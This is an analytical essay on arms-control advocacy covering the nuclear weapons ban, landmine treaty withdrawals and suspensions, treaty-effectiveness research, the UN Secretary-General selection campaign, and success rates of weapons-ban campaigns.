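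The ban could affect nuclear-armed states more concretely through their allies. Several NATO members host American nuclear bombs, and a host that joined the ban would have to get them removed. This would change where the bombs are and perhaps how the alliance plans to use them, though the United States could keep them all at home. So far no host has come close to joining. Germany observed the treaty's first meeting in 2022, but its representative said that joining "would collide with our membership in NATO", according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*. Germany also observed the second meeting in 2023 but stayed away from the third in March 2025. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that 49 member states and 34 observers attended the first meeting. The third drew 55 members and 31 observers, according to the Arms Control Association. The membership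 has grown, but mainly among states that were already sympathetic.

### Voters who agree and governments that do not move

Surveys suggest that campaigners could make progress through public opinion. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog ran a survey experiment on the ban in Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection. About three quarters of respondents who saw no argument against the treaty wanted Japan to join. Others first read objections a government might make, or learned that other people opposed joining, but neither turned the public against the treaty.

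*Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* tested in an experiment whether praise or shaming from other countries made people more willing to see their own country join a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons. Praise increased support and shaming did not. If the result carries over to nuclear weapons, the campaign's language about a defiant minority may do little to win support among voters in the countries concerned. But respondents gave up nothing by supporting a hypothetical treaty, and their answers cannot show what they would do if a government warned them about a real enemy.

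The larger difficulty is that governments have so far ignored the majorities these surveys find. Japan did not attend the March 2025 meeting even as an observer, which would have committed it to nothing. Pressure at home to observe was strong and had grown after Nihon Hidankyo, which represents survivors of the atomic bombs, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. In Spain, the Socialists abstained four months after the poll that found 80 per cent support. Most voters probably agree with the ban but do not choose a party because of it. A government can therefore disappoint them without losing many votes, while an angry ally can cause it problems within days.

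### Partial steps on landmines

The best evidence that a treaty can influence a holdout state comes from American landmine policy. In 2003 the law professor Lesley Wexler wrote about what she called "second-best responses", partial steps a government takes in response to shaming when it will not join a treaty. It might stop exporting the weapon, pay to clear mines elsewhere or promise to look for a substitute. Such steps can ease the criticism and prevent some harm while letting the government keep the option it cares about.

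In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower finds the same pattern in 25 years of American policy. Once officials had accepted that landmines were a humanitarian problem, they had to explain why they kept them, and a search for alternative technologies followed. In an earlier book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower argued more broadly that treaties such as the landmine ban and the Rome Statute can change what governments expect of one another even when the strongest states refuse to join.

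The sequence of American decisions supports part of this account:

- In October 1992 Congress halted exports of anti-personnel mines, five years before the treaty and in the same month that NGOs founded the international campaign.
- In 1998 President Clinton set 2006 as a target for joining, provided the armed forces had found alternatives.
- In 2004 President Bush dropped the target but promised to stop using mines that do not disarm themselves after 2010.
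- In 2014 President Obama renounced the use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea.
- In 2020 President Trump cancelled that policy, and in 2022 President Biden restored it.
- In late 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

The treaty cannot have caused the first step, though earlier advocacy in Washington may have. It probably contributed to the next three, because Clinton and Obama both measured their policies against it, and even Bush kept restricting the most dangerous mines after rejecting it. By 2014 the United States was observing most of the terms of a treaty it had refused to sign. The last two entries show how easily a president can undo such concessions. Members can leave a treaty too, but they have to give notice and explain their reasons to the other members.

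Landmines were also an easy case for this kind of influence. Obama and Biden both judged that American forces could do without the weapon everywhere except Korea, and both kept an exception there. Nuclear-armed states make that exception for their whole arsenals. A comparable partial step would be to shrink the stockpile or promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Since 2017, no nuclear-armed state has taken a step of that size and credited the nuclear ban for it.

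### Does the ban harm other arms control?

According to NTI, some opponents say the ban is divisive, could undermine the NPT and may deepen the disputes that already hold up disarmament. The NPT matters more to this argument than any other treaty because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it and it gives inspectors access to civilian nuclear plants in almost every country.

The NPT is in trouble. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and disputes stymied the latest conference (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. But the trouble began before the ban existed. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons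 of mass destruction in the Middle East. The 2022 conference failed because Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. Quarrels over the ban may have worsened relations among members, but they did not cause either failure.

Another worry is that a government could leave the NPT, join the ban and face weaker inspections, though no state has done so. The ban requires each member to keep at least the inspection arrangements it already had, but critics reasonably complain that the negotiators missed a chance to demand stricter ones.

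A more serious objection is that the campaign can pressure only governments that answer to voters and a free press. Spanish and Japanese campaigners can lobby their parliaments, while Russians and North Koreans who tried the same would risk prison. If the ban succeeded in a few NATO countries, it might weaken NATO's deterrent and leave its adversaries' untouched. That could make an attack more likely, increasing the danger the ban was meant to reduce. The calculation with 20 states leaves this out because it assumes that one state's restraint never makes another more dangerous.

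The ban's members reply that deterrence itself is the danger, because a single failure could be catastrophic. They add that the NPT obliges its nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament, and that non-nuclear states turned to a ban after waiting almost fifty years for them to do so. Their reply answers the charge of disloyalty to the NPT better than the worry about one-sided pressure. Whether a partial withdrawal of American protection would make Europe safer depends on how well deterrence works, which nobody can safely test.

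No government that relies on NATO's nuclear weapons has joined the ban, so for now both its benefit and its harm to the alliance are hypothetical. Opponents who call the ban powerless cannot easily also blame it for weakening NATO. Supporters have a similar difficulty, because the clearest proof that the ban was working would be a NATO member giving up nuclear protection, which is what opponents fear.

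## Whether the commitments last

No member of the nuclear ban treaty had nuclear weapons when it joined, so the treaty could not have changed what its members do with them. Some governments that joined the landmine treaty, however, held large stocks of mines and had plans for using them. That treaty has been in force for more than 27 years, long enough to show which governments kept their promises and which changed their minds.

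### What members did with their mines

The best evidence of changed conduct is on stockpiles. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual report of the merged landmine and cluster munition campaigns, counts 94 member states that have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Armies would probably have scrapped some of those mines anyway because of their age. The treaty gave each member four years to finish, but Greece and Ukraine still hold mines after missing their deadlines of March 2008 and June 2010.

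More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. By 2025 the campaign listed only twelve producers and potential producers, none of them members of the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Exports had almost stopped before the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, though the American moratorium on exports began before the treaty.

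Clearing land has gone much more slowly. Members have ten years to clear their territory, but 26 of the 32 that still had deadlines in 2025 had been working for at least twenty years. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 32 members have finished, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

Members "released" about 1,115 square kilometres of land in 2024, but 80 per cent of that came from surveys, without physical clearance. Teams worldwide cleared 175 square kilometres that year, according to MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025). In 2025 they cleared 163 square kilometres, 95 per cent of it in member states, and destroyed 115,453 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

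The treaty has little power over a member suspected of breaking it. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their border after explosions maimed Thai soldiers. Cambodia said the mines were old. A British mine expert who saw images of them judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Thailand requested clarification through the UN Secretary-General, a treaty procedure that carries no penalty of its own.

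### Why casualty counts are a poor test

Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020 and 10 per cent more than in 2024 (MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026)). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. These counts don't establish the ICRC's claim that the treaty has "dramatically reduced casualties", or the opposite claim a critic might make, that the recent rise proves it has failed.

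The campaign's yearly casualty counts fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again as new wars began. Common Dreams reports 165,724 recorded casualties from the treaty's entry into force through 2024, or about 6,400 a year. The figure for 2025 is slightly above that average.

Half of the 2025 land mine casualties were in two countries that have never joined the mine ban treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where civilians returned to contaminated land after the Assad government fell. Syria's count rose by 587, while the world total rose by 650. Most of the increase therefore came from people going home after a war in a non-member state, so we can learn almost nothing from it about whether members kept their word.

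The casualty totals also include those caused by weapons that the treaty does not ban, such as unexploded shells. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of 6,279 casualties, which was about a quarter of the total but three times the number they caused in 2020. Improvised mines caused another 2,077. The treaty covers improvised mines that a victim sets off, but the armed groups that lay many of them cannot join it.

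A country can also look more dangerous simply because researchers have had longer to count casualties. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, and by November the Monitor had found more than twice as many.

To measure the treaty's effect, researchers would need to know how many people mines would have hurt without it. Comparing members with non-members only partly helps, because governments that expect a war are less likely to join. The destroyed stockpiles are better evidence of changed conduct, but nobody knows how many of those 55 million mines armies would have laid.

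### The defence ministries take the issue back

In October 2024 Finland and its Nordic neighbours told the UN that they remained committed to the landmine treaty. Less than six months later Finland's prime minister announced that the government was preparing to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left too. According to ICBL-CMC, all five had regularly taken part in the treaty's meetings, voted for the annual UN resolution promoting it, and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine.

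Defence ministries drove the decision to withdraw in four of the five countries. On 18 March 2025 the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish defence ministers jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". In Finland, lawmakers and former defence and foreign affairs officials had campaigned to leave, and the government made its announcement after an unpublished review. The defence ministries' role in the other four countries contrasts with Canada, where the landmine ban had advanced when the foreign ministry took the issue over from the defence ministry.

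Military commanders had been much less keen to leave the landmine treaty. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that December that his country did not currently need to withdraw. Finland's armed forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines critical.

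Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for almost three years when Estonia's commander gave that advice, so the invasion alone does not explain why ministers took the opposite view three months later. In the meantime, Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025, and doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies may have made ministers want every weapon they could get. They may also have wanted to show voters and Moscow that they were serious.

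The treaty's exit rule gave them a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the state is at war by then, it must wait until the war ends. The rule makes it hard to abandon the ban during a conflict, but it also encourages a government that fears one to leave while still at peace. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would allow it to prepare for changes in its security.

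The withdrawals are already affecting what these governments plan to build. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland intend to produce millions of anti-personnel mines. Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) warns of the danger to civilians from Finland's plan.

Lebanon joined as the five left, so membership has fallen only from 166 to 162. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, praised Lebanon for joining despite grave security threats. A dangerous neighbour therefore does not by itself make a state leave or stay out. But most of the remaining members have no such neighbour, so their continued membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one.

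### How the old coalition responded

The campaign used many of its old methods. In June 2025 it gave the five governments and the treaty's president a petition with more than 80,000 signatures from across Europe. In a statement, 101 Nobel laureates warned of the danger to civilians, and 21 public figures, including Lloyd Axworthy, appealed to the five governments to reconsider.

At least 22 member states expressed concern about the withdrawals, including nine of the eleven governments that formed the core group by February 1997, but ICBL-CMC called the public reaction of members and others "relatively muted". In December 2025 Mark Hiznay, an editor of its report, was still urging governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning them (Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025)).

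None of the five governments changed course. In 1996 campaigners could offer ministers popularity and a leading role in something new. In 2025 they were asking governments to forgo a weapon for a treaty those governments had already decided was a risk. They had no minister like Ouellet or Axworthy in those cabinets, and most of their allies were in countries that were staying in the treaty.

### Ukraine's "suspension"

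Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw while it was at war, so on 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Its bill on the suspension relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". The argument is that Ukraine joined the ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

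ICBL-CMC rejects this. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and bars withdrawal during a conflict, so its drafters plainly had war in mind. War therefore cannot count as an unforeseen change that would excuse a member. ICBL-CMC also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the change-of-circumstances defence during armed conflict. This somewhat overstates Article 73, which provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The argument from the landmine treaty's own wording is stronger.

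Ukraine had already departed from the treaty in practice by accepting American mines in 2024. The campaign has found increasing signs that Ukraine also uses mines, though the scale is unclear. Other members can object, but they want Ukraine to survive, and Russia has mined Ukrainian territory far more extensively.

### Leaving the other treaties

Lithuania had left the cluster munition treaty first, at its defence minister's urging and over the same fear of Russia. It was the first country to do so, and its exit took effect twelve days before the four defence ministers called for leaving the landmine ban. These are the main completed withdrawals from the treaties discussed so far:

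| Treaty | State | Notice | Took effect | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Burundi | October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | The prosecutor had begun examining political violence there |
| Criminal court | Philippines | March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | The prosecutor had begun examining killings in its "war on drugs" |
| Paris Agreement | United States | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Trump had replaced Obama |
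| Cluster munitions | Lithuania | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Russia had invaded Ukraine |
| Paris Agreement | United States | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Trump had replaced Biden |
| Landmines | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The threat from Russia had grown |
| Landmines | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The same |
| Landmines | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The same |

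Governments have generally turned against the International Criminal Court when it threatened their own leaders or their allies. Hungary announced its departure in April 2025 while hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for whom the court had issued an arrest warrant. Its formal notification that June started the year's notice required by the court's statute. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger said in September 2025 that they were leaving immediately, despite that requirement. Some governments have stayed in the court but ignored its warrants, as Mongolia did when it received Vladimir Putin in 2024 without arresting him.

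Leaving the International Criminal Court gives limited protection, because the court keeps its power over crimes committed while a state was a member. Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, even though the Philippines had left the court. Gambia and South Africa both gave notice of withdrawal in 2016 but then cancelled it, Gambia after a change of president and South Africa after one of its own courts ruled against the government. Ukraine became the court's 125th member in January 2025.

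The United States never joined the court but has tried to stop it from investigating Americans and Israelis. In June 2020 Trump authorised sanctions that froze any American assets of targeted court officials and barred Americans from doing business with them. Biden lifted them in April 2021. Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, and by the end of that year they covered the prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges.

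The Paris Agreement shows how far membership can depend on an election. The United States had been out for fifteen weeks when Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump withdrew again at the first opportunity. No other government left during the first absence. Voluntary targets had helped bring the United States into the agreement, but the next president still withdrew.

In each case the treaty had come to require more than the government was willing to do. The circumstances otherwise differed, as do the chances that each country will rejoin. A new president can rejoin the Paris Agreement within weeks. The governments that fear Russia are unlikely to give up mines again while that fear lasts, whoever wins the next election. A leader under investigation by the court has a personal reason to stay out, which a successor may not share.

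### Do treaties work in general?

A few treaties chosen because campaigners fought for them cannot show how treaties usually perform. A much broader 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues reached the conclusion in its title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The ten-year project searched 11 databases, sifted 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties with statistics, Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, he says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*. They covered 53 treaties.

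Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Human rights, environmental, humanitarian and other treaties mostly did not, and some may have made things worse. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was linked to a rise in child labour.

The review found that enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed likely to help, and Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments considered normal, rather than through the slower legal effects of ratification. This is fairly encouraging for campaigners, who work largely to change norms.

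The pooled result doesn't show how well every treaty worked, because it puts very different outcomes, such as trade flows and torture, on one scale. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, illustrates the danger with a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Recording this as both five pounds of success and five of failure, then averaging the two, would suggest that the diet did nothing. Hoffman's team anticipated part of this problem in its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which called for separate analyses by policy area, type of outcome and study design. But even within one policy area, an average can hide a treaty that worked well among several that did not.

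Researchers also have to guess what would have happened without each treaty, which is hard because governments do not join at random. If a study finds no clear effect, the treaty may have failed, or the data may have been too poor to show that it worked.

Adding penalties to a disarmament treaty could also deter governments from joining or drive members out. Governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already want to keep, such as trade agreements, where each side gains from the other's compliance. Of the treaties in the table, the International Criminal Court's has the strongest enforcement, and Burundi and the Philippines left after the court began examining events in their countries.

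## How often such campaigns succeed

Daws lists five campaigns as evidence for smart coalitions and presents all five as successes. Estimating a new campaign's chances also requires knowing how many comparable campaigns failed. Five successes would mean a success rate of 50 per cent if there were ten comparable campaigns in total, but only 10 per cent if there were fifty.

Failed campaigns are much harder to find than successful ones. They usually run out of money and their staff move to other jobs, whereas scholars write books about campaigns that end in a signing ceremony and sometimes a Nobel Prize. Studying only the successful campaigns creates selection bias. Researchers may find that all of them had a simple slogan and a helpful minister without noticing that many failed campaigns had both.

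### Make Poverty History

Make Poverty History, one of Daws's examples, campaigned too late to have had the influence claimed for it. Together First says it "helped incubate" the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty, hunger and disease by 2015. This British coalition of charities, unions and churches campaigned in 2005, but governments had agreed on most of the goals' substance in the Millennium Declaration of September 2000, and the UN published the list a year later. The goals owed more to targets that aid ministers had adopted in 1996 through the OECD, an economic organisation of rich countries.

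Daws may have been thinking of Jubilee 2000, the earlier debt campaign, or may have meant that Make Poverty History publicised goals that already existed. Make Poverty History actually targeted the July 2005 summit of G8 leaders at Gleneagles, Scotland, where they promised to cancel debts and greatly increase aid. Finance ministers had settled the debt deal in June, three weeks before the campaign's huge march in Edinburgh, and the British government, which hosted the summit, already wanted it. By 2010, donors had increased aid to Africa by much less than they had promised. The campaign may well have helped ministers who agreed with it, but it is a poor example of a coalition changing reluctant governments' positions.

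### Opening up the choice of a Secretary-General

The 1 for 7 Billion campaign has a much better claim to success. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, whose five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can each veto a candidate. For seventy years the Council sent the Assembly one name and the Assembly approved it. The process had no published criteria, call for nominations or hearings (Terlingen 2017, *A Better Process, a Stronger UN Secretary-General*). Candidates often promised senior UN jobs to the permanent members' nationals in return for support.

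NGOs first tried to change this in 2006. The World Federalist Movement, which also ran the coalition for the criminal court, brought together thirteen organisations to demand an open process, and Canada submitted a proposal. But by the time the Assembly's working group discussed it seriously, the United States had already settled on Ban Ki-moon, and Russia and China agreed soon afterwards.

Eleven of the thirteen tried again in November 2014, this time more than two years before the vacancy. They joined with Avaaz and the World Federation of United Nations Associations to launch 1 for 7 Billion, which eventually had over 750 supporting NGOs. Their main allies were the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 120 member states, and a group of 25 small and mid-sized states that wanted the UN to be more accountable. Estonia and Costa Rica led the smaller group's work on the issue. The campaign gave diplomats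 background papers, showed that its proposals were based on earlier UN resolutions, and published charts of governments' positions that highlighted the opponents. It did much of this in public, so it is another campaign that doesn't fit well with Daws's description of quiet work.

In September 2015 the Assembly adopted resolution 69/321, which set broad criteria for choosing the Secretary-General and called for a public list of candidates, with their CVs, and for meetings with the candidates. The Assembly's president, Mogens Lykketoft of Denmark, turned those meetings into webcast hearings. Thirteen people stood, seven of them women. The campaign did not limit the Secretary-General to one longer term, give the Assembly a choice of several names, or get a woman into the post.

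The two attempts are fairly close to a controlled comparison, because mostly the same NGOs made similar demands, failing the first time and succeeding the second. Starting earlier was an important difference, but not the only one. By 2014 the Assembly was more frustrated with the Council, and it soon had a president, Lykketoft, who wanted reform. The group led by Estonia and Costa Rica had tried and failed to win agreement on selection criteria in the summer of 2014, before the campaign began. This suggests that sympathetic governments needed help, though some of that help came from the Non-Aligned Movement.

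Terlingen sat on the campaign's steering committee, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *Assessment and next steps*, so her account needs some outside support. Security Council Report (2017), an independent research group that follows the Council, says that Assembly discussions since 1997 had "led to no change in the process". It mentions both a strong civil society campaign and a new mood among member states. Lykketoft called the campaign "instrumental" in a testimonial on the website of UNA-UK, a British charity that promotes the UN and helped to found the campaign. UNA-UK also provides the secretariat for Together First, so the organisation behind Daws's list had a stake in one of the examples on it.

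It is less clear that the new process changed who got the job. António Guterres, who is Portuguese, led every Council poll in 2016, although Russia had backed Eastern Europe's claim to the post. Terlingen doubts that he would have won under the old system. But the permanent members, who had accepted more publicity before the vote, kept all their power over it. The Council still voted in secret, and its members never met to compare the candidates with the Assembly's criteria.

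### The 2026 selection as a second test

The campaign renamed itself 1 for 8 Billion and again started early, this time on the selection of Guterres's successor. In September 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/327, under which the process should start and end in set quarters of the year and candidates should disclose their funding. In *New ground rules for UN Secretary-General selection*, 1 for 8 Billion welcomed both changes but regretted that the Assembly had not committed to appointing a woman.

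Security Council Report (2026) describes how the permanent members, usually united, resisted a deadline for nominations, a detailed job description and any request for more than one name. One diplomat said nobody needs a job description "if you are going to pick who gets the job". An early paper "deplored" that no woman had ever been Secretary-General, but the United States, Argentina and a few others had the wording softened to "notes with regret". Unlike earlier resolutions of its kind, the final text did not mention civil society.

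Governments were more favorable to the campaign in their speeches. According to 1 for 8 Billion's *Takeaways from our UNGA event 'A New Vision for Global Leadership'* (2025), Costa Rica's foreign minister said that civil society and states had together brought the process "out of the shadows" in 2015 and 2016. 1 for 8 Billion also reports that at least four candidates promised during the 2026 race to follow the campaign's principles for honest campaigning.

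Terlingen predicted in 2017 that the Council would find it much harder to veto an outstanding candidate, because the Assembly "will not stand for it". The prediction has not held up well so far. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, led most of the Council's polls from July 2026 onwards. In the tenth, on 30 November, she received 11 votes in favour and 4 against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). She needed only nine votes in favour, but two of the votes against came from permanent members, which can veto a candidate. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Council was still divided on 4 December, less than four weeks before the end of Guterres's term. In 2016 the Council had chosen a candidate by 6 October.

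Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026) quotes Guterres blaming the deadlock on "dramatic geopolitical divides". He is probably right, and no NGO could have prevented the wars behind those divides. But the deadlock shows how little the reform constrains the permanent members when they disagree. The campaign may still succeed in getting a woman chosen, since the three leading candidates in the tenth poll were all women, whereas the best-placed woman in the last poll of 2016 came fourth.

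Daws's five examples are two treaties, one partial reform, one campaign that came too late to have the effect he describes, and one climate portal that nobody has clearly identified.

### Ten weapons campaigns under one rule

To estimate a success rate, we need to choose cases without regard to how they ended. One workable rule is to count campaigns since 1990 in which NGOs in several countries sought a new global treaty on a type of weapon or on the arms trade. The table lists ten such campaigns. In the table, "declaration" means a text in which governments make commitments that are not legally binding.

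| Campaign | Began | Outcome | Have the United States, Russia and China joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Early 1990s | Binding treaty, 1995 | All three |
| Landmines | 1992 | Binding treaty, 1997 | None |
| Abolition 2000, for a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons | 1995 | Nothing | No text to join |
| Small arms | 1999 | Declaration, 2001 | All three |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | Binding treaty, 2008 | None |
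| Arms trade | 2003 | Binding treaty, 2013 | China only |
| Depleted uranium | 2003 | Nothing | No text to join |
| Nuclear ban | 2007 | Binding treaty, 2017 | None |
| Explosive weapons in towns | 2011 | Declaration, 2022 | United States only |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | Nothing so far | No text to join |

Some of these campaigns are much less famous than the one against landmines. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, with Sweden as their main government ally, campaigned against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. Governments banned these lasers in October 1995, at the same Vienna conference that was failing to agree on landmines. Abolition 2000 brought together hundreds of peace groups to demand that governments agree by 2000 on a treaty eliminating nuclear weapons. The campaign against depleted uranium, a dense metal used in shells that pierce tanks, persuaded Belgium to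 pass a national ban, but at the UN it has won only resolutions calling for more information and research.

The success rate depends heavily on what we are willing to call success.

| Definition of success | Campaigns that qualify | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agreed on a treaty or a declaration | 7 | 70% |
| Governments adopted a binding treaty | 5 | 50% |
| A binding treaty, and members destroyed large stocks of the weapon | 2 | 20% |
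| A binding treaty that at least one of the three major powers has joined | 2 | 20% |
| A binding treaty that all three have joined | 1 | 10% |

A 50 per cent success rate for binding treaties is impressive, given how rarely governments agree to give up weapons, but it is also very uncertain. Even if these ten campaigns were a random sample of all such campaigns, five successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. The campaigns are also not independent, because Human Rights Watch worked on most of them, and two leaders of the cluster munition campaign later founded Article 36, which has worked on nuclear, explosive and autonomous weapons. Some of the successes may therefore reflect the skill of a small group of people rather than a method others could copy.

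The rate also depends on which borderline cases are counted. Some people would leave out the lasers, because two organisations ran most of that campaign without a broad coalition, and that would lower the rate for treaties to four in nine. Others would leave out autonomous weapons, because those talks are still under way, and that would raise it to five in nine. The list almost certainly misses some failures, so 50 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low. Adding ten largely forgotten failures, for example, would lower the rate to 25 per cent.

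### The causes that leading NGOs turn down

Many proposals fail before they become campaigns. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, studied how the best-connected NGOs decide which proposals to support. Her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) follows three that struggled for attention: ending the circumcision of infant boys, compensating civilians harmed in lawful attacks, and banning killer robots. Human Rights Watch eventually took up the proposed ban on killer robots, and a global campaign followed within months.

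For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues asked focus groups of people who worked on human security how their organisations chose issues. The participants named five sets of influences, including the political climate and the talents of whoever was promoting the idea. But when they judged particular proposals, they relied mostly on two of these, the features of the issue and their organisation's relations with others in the network. A large NGO might not take up a good cause because it seemed to belong to another group, or because no organisation the NGO respected had endorsed it.

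Large NGOs have limited staff and prefer causes they think they can win, so the record of famous campaigns makes an outsider's chances look better than they are. Their support probably helps, but some of the causes they choose would have done fairly well anyway. The most influential organisations never committed to the depleted uranium campaign as they did to the landmines campaign. We cannot tell from the outcome alone whether their weaker support caused it to fail or whether they held back because they expected it to fail.

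### Opponents organise too

The American political scientist Clifford Bob argues in *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012) that the result of these campaigns often depends on a contest between rival networks of activists. Conservative groups also build international networks, find sympathetic governments and lobby at the UN, but histories of these campaigns usually overlook them and describe only NGOs opposing reluctant governments.

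Gun control is one of his main examples. While NGOs were building a global network against small arms, the American gun lobby, led by the National Rifle Association (NRA), formed a federation with shooting groups from other countries. At the UN conference of July 2001, the American delegation, led by John Bolton, refused to accept limits on civilian gun ownership or a ban on supplying arms to rebels. Because the conference worked by consensus, it dropped both. In 2005 Brazilians voted on whether to ban the sale of guns to civilians. The ban led in early polls, but almost two thirds voted against it after a campaign in which opponents drew on the NRA's arguments.

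The gun lobby had a committed ally in Washington and a simple message about rights, so by most definitions it belonged to a smart coalition too. It also had the easier task, because under consensus it needed only one government to refuse. It kept its influence after the arms trade treaty passed, and in April 2019 President Trump announced at the NRA's annual convention that the United States would withdraw its signature. Few civilians felt strongly about keeping landmines, but millions of Americans own guns and vote accordingly, so an estimate of a campaign's chances should take account of who would organise against it.

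### What surveys and statistics add

Statistical studies can include many more organisations than a case history, but they measure influence more crudely. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, in *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), surveyed more than 400 NGOs that worked with five international bodies, and interviewed officials. They found more support for the idea that influence comes mainly from giving officials information in return for access than for explanations based on money, membership of international networks or the ability to mobilise the public. This fits what happened in Rome, where small delegations relied on NGO reports to follow the talks.

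But the survey relied on the NGOs' own estimates of their influence. An organisation that meets officials every week may easily overestimate how much those officials listen, and groups that gave up in frustration are less likely to have taken part. Influencing a body's decisions is also much easier than bringing about a new treaty.

*Shaming and Blaming* (2012), by Amanda Murdie and David Davis, used a database of news reports rather than campaigners' assessments of their own work. It compared criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations with how those governments treated people. International criticism did little by itself, but governments improved when human rights groups were also active inside the country, or when other states and organisations added pressure. This supports the general idea that coalitions can be effective, though the study measured human rights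 abuses, not positions on treaties.

### Testing the usual explanations

People who explain the successful campaigns tend to cite the same five conditions: a simple demand, visible victims, a weapon of low military value, a committed foreign ministry and negotiations that don't require consensus. Ten campaigns are too few to test these conditions together, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. A single campaign can still show that a condition is not strictly necessary, by succeeding without it, or not sufficient, by failing with it.

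The arms trade treaty is the clearest exception to Buitelaar and Ponzio's warning about complicated issues. It requires governments to assess the risk that each export will contribute to serious abuses, rather than banning any weapon. Campaigners had to explain rules on ammunition, parts and brokers, yet the General Assembly adopted the treaty in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3. The campaign against depleted uranium weapons had a simpler demand and got no treaty. The International Criminal Court's statute was also extremely complicated, but its supporters could describe its aim in one sentence. Campaigns may need an aim that is easy to state, even if the treaty itself is complicated.

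Photographs of people who had lost legs to landmines greatly helped the campaign against those weapons. But governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them in any numbers, when hardly anyone had been hurt by one. Campaigners asked people to imagine soldiers coming home blind, and that was apparently enough to win the ban. Small arms kill far more people each year than landmines do, yet the campaign against them won only a declaration.

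Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer examine both conditions in *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) by comparing the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against lasers and landmines. They argue that the campaign copied a strategy that had worked for different kinds of weapons. Autonomy is harder to define and to photograph than a landmine because it is a function that engineers can add to many systems, not an object that an army can destroy. Rosert and Sauer recommend rethinking the forum, the main message and the design of the rules. Campaigners have partly done so by calling for a mixture of bans and regulations, but the negotiations still run by consensus.

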